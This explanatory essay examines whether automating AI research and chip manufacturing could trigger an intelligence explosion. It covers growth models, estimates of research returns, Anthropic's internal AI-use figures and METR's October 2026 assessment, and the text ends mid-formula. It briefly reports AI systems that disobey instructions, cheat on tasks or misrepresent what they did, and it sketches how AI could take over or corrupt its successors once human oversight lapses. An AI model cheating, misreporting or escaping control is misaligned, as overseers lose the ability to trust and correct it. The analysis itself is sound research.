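# Automating AI research and chip manufacturing: how fast it could transform the world, and whether people would keep control

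## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help make better AI systems. The leading AI companies already do this, and by itself it need not speed anything up. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of advances into months or less. An industrial explosion is rapid and accelerating growth of production once machines can build more machines without human labour. In one argument that combines the two, AI improves both AI and the chips it runs on, and robots build chip factories, power plants and more robots, until the whole cycle runs without people. Those who take this argument seriously think the cycle could transform the economy within years, and that people could lose control of the systems running it.

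*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent recent statement of the argument. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they all wrote in a personal capacity. They focus on software and call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

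### Models, copies and chips

An AI model is a file containing a very large number of numerical settings. During training, chips run the model over enormous quantities of text, code and practice problems and slightly adjust the settings, a process that can take three months or more for a leading model. Running the trained model, which engineers call "inference", produces an answer without changing the settings, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. A company pays for the training once and can then load the same file onto as many chips as it has, whereas each additional human engineer needs about twenty years of schooling.

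Compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas, limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI had enough compute in 2025 to run about seven million "AI workers" with the abilities of GPT-5. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites this figure alongside a guess that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. GPT-5 could not do a researcher's job, so the seven million figure measures only how many copies the chips could run. But Chan and colleagues estimate that if a model reached expert level and needed similar compute to run, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

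Better algorithms get more work out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and 80,000 Hours estimates that it has recently improved a little over threefold a year. At a threefold rate, the same chips that could run 10 million digital workers could run 270 million after three years' worth of progress.

New chips come out of a long supply chain. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuits but owns no chip factory. A factory, called a fab, prints the circuits onto discs of silicon, and the most important fabs belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Fabs use lithography machines, which project the patterns with light, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. A packager then joins the finished processor to memory chips and wires them together; TSMC also does much of this work for AI chips. How soon an improvement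 helps depends on where it enters the chain. A fab can often start printing a new design without delay, but a better lithography machine doesn't help until ASML has built it and a fab has installed it.

### The steps, and where each could fail

Each of the seven steps below is a premise, and any of them could turn out false.

1. AI systems come to do AI research. The work is mostly digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched records of how their own staff do it, so Chan and colleagues think machines may well take it over before most other work. AI is already an integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, observe. Helping is not the same as replacing, though. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe large remaining gaps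 in their models' judgement about which goals to pursue, and they allow that more training of the present kind might never close them.

2. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce makes better AI. After full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years, by the estimate of Chan and colleagues; the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Against this, ideas get harder to find, experiments use up compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run stays long however many researchers are waiting for it.

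3. AI designs better chips, so that the same number of fabs turns out more compute. Here the machines have less to learn from. Much chip engineering rests on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, and a new process has to prove itself in a physical experiment.

4. Robots build and run the fabs, the power plants, the mines and more robots. Anyone can copy software, but somebody or something has to build each robot, a contrast that Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, put at the start of their analysis. Informed people disagree widely about this premise. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that AI able to sustain itself in this way is nearly imminent. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

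5. The number of human workers stops limiting output. Today, a firm that doubles its machines without doubling its staff gets much less than double the output. If a factory can also make the workers, both can double together and output roughly doubles with them, ready for reinvestment in the next round. The premise fails if a few necessary tasks still require people, whether for technical or for legal reasons. The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links", in one of the many passages that Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has collected, and he holds that the vast majority of them must go before growth accelerates.

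6. The resulting systems can do most human work. Cotra's reasoning, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, is that making chips from raw materials up takes such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that machines better at it without people than with them would be better at practically any physical task. Yet AI could also stay lopsided, superb at mathematics and code and poor at enough else that the economy carries on much as before.

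7. Such systems could take over if people fail to keep them under control. Cotra thinks that by then it would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to, since every country would depend on an automated military. Chan and colleagues point to an earlier danger: as people do less of the research, they lose both the occasions and the expertise to catch faults, and a system with the wrong aims could corrupt its successors. Whether systems would have such aims is a separate matter, and so is whether AI could speed up safety research enough to keep pace.

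The steps do not form a single chain, so multiplying their seven probabilities would not give the chance of trouble. Chip making could feed back on itself even if automated software research stalled. Some economists expect this, with growth building over five to twenty years. People could also lose control of AI after the software steps alone, long before robots build anything.

### Three loops and three explosions

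The steps contain three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods, data and code used to build the next AI. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research and design work that makes each chip better. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, as well as the factories, tools, materials and power needed to produce them. This division comes from a 2025 paper by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls the chip-design loop "chip technology".

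Improvements in software, chip technology and chip production differ most in how long they take to have an effect. A better training method helps once someone has trained a model with it, which takes about three months, and adjustments to an existing model help sooner. Fabs have to adopt a better chip technology and then print a useful stock of chips, which takes many months. More chip production needs new fabs, which take years to build. Automation would probably arrive in the same order. AI companies already hold the data on software research and can test the results on a computer, while chip production involves thousands of kinds of physical work and depends on robotics, where progress has been slower.

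The size of the initial jump also differs between software and chip production. According to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a leading lab had only a few hundred people working on software research in March 2025. Automation could turn them into the equivalent of millions without any new construction. Chip production couldn't jump this way, because the first automated builders would still have to wait years for their first fab. But a large initial jump would not by itself be an explosion, because progress could rise to several times its old speed and then slow down again if each round of improvement made the next one harder to achieve.

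Forethought distinguishes three kinds of explosion by how many of the loops are needed to keep progress accelerating. A software explosion needs only the first loop and would be the most sudden. An "AI-technology" explosion needs both software and chip design. A "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops and would probably start slowest. Forethought's rough odds that progress would accelerate, once machines do all the relevant work, were about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design added and 90% with chip production as well. The 90% figure is so high because doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, and improvements in robot technology would add to that growth. It deserves less weight than it first appears to, because it applies only if robots already do all the labour of chip making, and it leaves out regulation and war.

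The room for growth widens in the same way. Forethought measures it in effective compute, which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as if they were extra chips. It guesses that effective compute could grow by twelve factors of ten through software before reaching physical limits, eighteen with better chips as well, and twenty-three with more chips too, using energy captured on Earth. So even if software alone failed to produce an explosion, one could still happen. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops take over, slowly at first and later very fast. In another, the two design loops are never enough for an explosion, and a full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. In a third, software improves a millionfold or more within months, which yields technology good enough to shorten the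 delays in chip making as well.

### Steady doubling and accelerating doubling

"Exponential" often serves as a synonym for "explosive", but the two differ. Let A stand for the size of something that feeds its own growth, such as a stock of robots or the capability of an AI system. A common model, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

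where k sets the overall pace and p says how strongly size feeds back into growth. With p equal to 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. With p above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With p below 1, each takes longer. The table gives the years needed to reach a given size when the first doubling takes two years in every case.

| Multiple of starting size | Each doubling takes twice as long (p = 0) | Steady doubling (p = 1) | Each doubling takes half as long (p = 2) |
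|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 62 | 10 | 3.88 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 | 3.996 |

All three double in the first two years, but after three years the slowest has reached 2.5 times its starting size and the fastest 4 times. The right-hand column shows an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. In it, AI researchers do the work of doubling computer speed, and they run on those same computers. Each doubling therefore makes them twice as fast and halves the time needed for the next, so the calculated speed becomes infinite by the end of year four. Real chip progress has required ever more labour and money, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. The claim is only that such a curve might fit for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capability, before some limit slows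 the growth.

Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which matters for any loop that includes a factory or a training run. Generation time is how long one trip round the loop takes, regardless of the gain. Doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings that one trip brings. A loop that takes three months and multiplies capability by 16, which is four doublings, has a doubling time of about three weeks, but a new generation still arrives only once every three months. However large the gains become, growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and fast enough to cause trouble.

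### Why "unquestionably" does not follow

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine might help write its own programs. In 1965 his wartime colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

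Good's date was wrong, and his argument has a gap. As Ord notes, Good assumes that the process repeats, with each better machine designing one better still. Even if it does, the gains can shrink. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the next gain is 5%, and the gains keep halving, then every machine improves on its maker, as Good supposed, but capability levels off about 21% above where it began. The missing premise is what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. It holds, as Cunningham quotes it, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee this. Researchers now treat it as an empirical question, asking whether doubling research effort at least doubles algorithmic efficiency. Favaro and Clark,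 whose employer is trying to build such systems, write that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable".

Good wrote that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Forethought and Cunningham both use the usual shorter quotation, which omits this condition. The Decoder's reprint of Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, includes it.

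## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Building a leading AI model takes both engineering (writing code and keeping training runs going) and research (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). At the leading companies, AI systems now do most of the coding and run many of the experiments, while people still make most of the decisions about what is worth doing. Anthropic has published more figures on this than any other company, but they cover lines of code, staff opinion and test scores, none of which directly measures the speed of progress.

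### Code, output and supervision

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The second figure counts the lines entering Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some lines, and ordinary programs generated some of the untraced ones, so people typed well under a fifth. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. Line counts don't show who decided what the code should do, or whether anyone needed it.

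The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic probably would not have given an engineer four years to do this, so the fixes did not save that much time.

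Asking staff for estimates is one attempt to get round this problem. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about the projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain is very unlikely, because it would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including the thinking and the meetings. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had similar doubts about an earlier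 staff survey and criticised its sample size, framing and poorly calibrated answers.

Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%, according to company measurements that Chan and colleagues cite. This figure measures AI's share of the work, not its share of the progress, and one good decision about a training run can matter more than a hundred routine jobs. When METR's staff examined Anthropic that autumn, they understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, so much of the 26% was presumably less critical work.

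Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, together with outside tests, as evidence that the best systems now finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. OpenAI has also reported using AI in practically every part of the company, including agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps, running code and using other software) that help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation, though to varying degrees. These reports show how widely the companies use AI, but not how much slower the work would go without it. Chan and colleagues also describe the voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven.

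### Longer tasks

Outside tests provide a check on the companies' own numbers. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Under the older trend, they doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

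A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that someone could safely hand it three days of any engineer's work. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from ones with checkable answers. METR had to write harder tasks to measure a horizon this long, because Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, had already come close to the top of the old range. On the coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

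Anthropic runs a small test that resembles part of a researcher's work. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Engineers have already worked much more on real training code than on this starting code, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. The result is useful mainly as a comparison with the earlier model and with a skilled person.

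In the most complete demonstration so far, AI agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored attempts on a scale from the weak supervisor's performance to the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which shared findings and designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

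### Choosing what to try

Even if AI can run nearly any experiment that someone specifies, the evidence on whether it can pick good ones is still early and limited. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. They also describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. However, one accepted paper doesn't show how often such a pipeline produces papers worth reading.

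Anthropic has tested models' research judgement, with mixed results. It found 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

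The other test asks which of two research proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers discuss and score such pairs, and kept the 92 on which the researchers felt most confident. A single researcher would agree with the others an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than whether the research succeeds, because a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. However, nothing in the other results suggests that this explains a score of 60%. Choosing a research direction is also closer to what senior researchers do than choosing the next experiment.

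OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes how the company tested the model before release, also records research debugging tasks that GPT-6 fails but that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues, who report this, add that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. People then have to check the work, which takes up part of the time saved. Chan and colleagues also cite a March 2026 analysis of SWE-bench, a standard test in which a model repairs a real bug and passes if the repaired program passes the project's own tests. The analysis found that developers would not merge many of the passing repairs into the real project.

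### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measurements shows directly whether AI is improving faster because AI helps to build it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most serious outside attempt to find out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for this but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR could not freely inspect Anthropic's internal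 systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even when older tests have become too easy. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's simpler description of the result, that the company's benchmark gains in the year to October 2026 about equalled those of the previous two years combined.

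The figure depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR results from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed somewhat about this. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, and performance on messier work may have improved less.

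METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It is less sure about the start of the acceleration in late 2025, when other factors probably played a part. Its claim is mainly about why progress is still fast now.

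Readers cannot check that claim, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to keep back confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

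Anthropic's own reports show why an outside opinion was useful. In August 2026 it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this because its most concrete tests were becoming unable to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

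The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company has to recognise "dramatic acceleration" when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

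### Other explanations for the faster progress

The most interesting objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who accepts METR's numbers but disputes the cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. Progress at the frontier of AI roughly doubled in speed once before, in mid-to-late 2024, and that acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. It coincided with reasoning models, which companies train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a very similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The frontier is not now moving at four times its original speed, as it should be if AI assistance had added a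 second doubling to the first.

This would also explain why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when METR included all developers. Epoch AI likewise dates a clear acceleration in several measures to the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR has partly conceded the point by allowing for other causes in late 2025. Its view of 2026 rests on the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute yet.

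Others have fitted different lines to the same chart. Anthropic's Mythos models are a new and stronger family, and the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrives, with the same pace before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper climb. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump plus a smaller speedup, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, fits the data quite well. If so, AI may still have sped up progress, but by less than METR's central estimate.

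A few more data points would be of limited help. After a one-off gain from a training method, progress should follow a new, steady line, while growing help from AI might bend the line upwards. But ideas also get harder to find, and if AI's growing help only made up for that, the line would stay straight too. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the researchers could have achieved without AI, and Anthropic withheld that sort of evidence.

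### Why doubled progress takes far more than doubled work

A large gap between eight times the code and perhaps twice the progress is to be expected, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If it took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would finish the whole job only twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it, and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

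Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the calculation in the other direction. She asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. She had no part in METR's project and had not seen the redacted evidence. Capability grows through more training compute as well as through better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, she takes two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour, L, and compute for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, a common simple model is

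$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With C unchanged, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when progress is fast, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. She means that each researcher would in effect do ten days' work in one day, which is more than Anthropic could get by hiring ten times as many people.

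Cotra's answer depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour counted for two thirds and compute for one third, the same two- to threefold gain in methods would need only about three to five times the labour, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. She notes that her tenfold estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put their gain from the company's internal models at about twelvefold. These reports give her estimate some support, but they are the same kind of evidence as the fourfold estimate from March, which Anthropic thought was too high.

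## Would automated software research keep speeding up?

If AI systems took over all software research, the research workforce would suddenly become much larger and progress would speed up sharply. Whether it kept speeding up would depend on two opposing effects. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling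 instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third is quicker. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### From the Jones model to a threshold of 1

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research progress in 1995. Applied to AI, it relates the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, A, to the amount of research labour, L, and to how much researchers have already achieved:

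$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for someone else's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

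$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Progress can stay steady only if the workforce keeps growing. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress has required far more researchers over time.

Now replace the people with AI. The amount of AI labour is the compute available for running AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency, because doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. Putting CA in place of L gives

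$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

In the software loop C stays fixed, so whether growth speeds up depends only on the exponent λ − β. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1.

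The simplest case has no crowding, so λ is 1 and β is 1/r. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.79 at r = 1.5 and about 1.19 at r = 0.8. The table applies both factors to a first doubling of 100 days.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second doubling | 119 days | 100 days | 79 days |
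| Third doubling | 141 days | 100 days | 63 days |
| Tenth doubling | 476 days | 100 days | 12.5 days |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 6.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |

Crowding would bring the figures in all three columns closer together. If λ were 0.5 and r were 1.5, each doubling would still take 0.89 times as long as the last. So r determines whether progress speeds up, and the size of λ − β determines how sharply.

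Ord uses the letter r differently from Eth and Davidson. His r is the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the p in the general equation for steady and accelerating growth. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but other values differ. With λ at 1, an r of 1.5 in Eth and Davidson's sense is 1.33 in Ord's, and an r of 0.8 is 0.75.

Progress could still be fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and extra chips combined, but the systems being improved could already do all AI research. If the first doubling took only three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at the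 pace of early 2025 and the second about one and a half years' worth, so society could have a very difficult first year even though progress was slowing throughout.

However high r is now, it must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. By their rough figures, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of thirty, and the largest training runs of early 2025 already used close to a hundred times as many. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, that alone would be a large improvement.

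### What past research implies about r

The same equation describes human researchers, so r can be estimated before research is automated. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and research labour every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.33.

Efficiency is fairly easy to measure in a field with a standard test, but research labour is harder to measure. For image recognition, Epoch AI counted the authors who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also counted authors for *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in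 the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two of these estimates with earlier ones. The table adds the other fields that Eth and Davidson consider.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition, earlier analysis | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
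| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third field is 0.38 to 2.71, which is wide enough to allow almost any conclusion. The lower half of the table is also weak evidence about language models. The chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming did not rely on deep learning, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures savings in data, not compute. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by 7% annual growth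 in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating that figure with particular caution.

Their own best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. They reach it by adjusting the measured figures upwards, because most measurements leave out two kinds of progress. One is improvement after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which they think might as much as double r. The other is new abilities, which efficiency measures miss and which might double r again. Both adjustments are judgements, though Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements after the main training run are worth about as much each year as improvements to the training algorithms.

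The estimate of r may also need adjusting downwards, because compute grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce. Chan and colleagues explain that attributing all the progress to researchers may credit them with gains that came from extra compute, or that they could not have made without it. If so, r would be lower with compute fixed than the past record implies. Counting authors can bias r in either direction. A narrow count misses people in neighbouring fields who contributed ideas, and a broad one includes people who did not, which matters if the two groups grew at different rates. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested this kind of model mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether it still works when the workforce grows a thousandfold in a year or two.

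### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues also calculate what would happen if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimates and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take about 76% as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress would become ten times as fast after eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings would take about 17 months.

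The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. But the result also depends on r not falling much while efficiency rises more than 350-fold, and the calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data and any minimum time for training a model.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd. Crowding should keep this exponent at or below 1, and both Ord and Tadepalli assume this. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their progress by 2.6. It seems more likely that some of the progress came from compute, which was growing at the same time, than that researchers helped each other that much. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still extremely fast, so the larger uncertainty is whether r is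 above 1 at all.

### A test for partly automated research

All of this assumes that AI already does the whole job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, devised a test that can apply earlier. They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires

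$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

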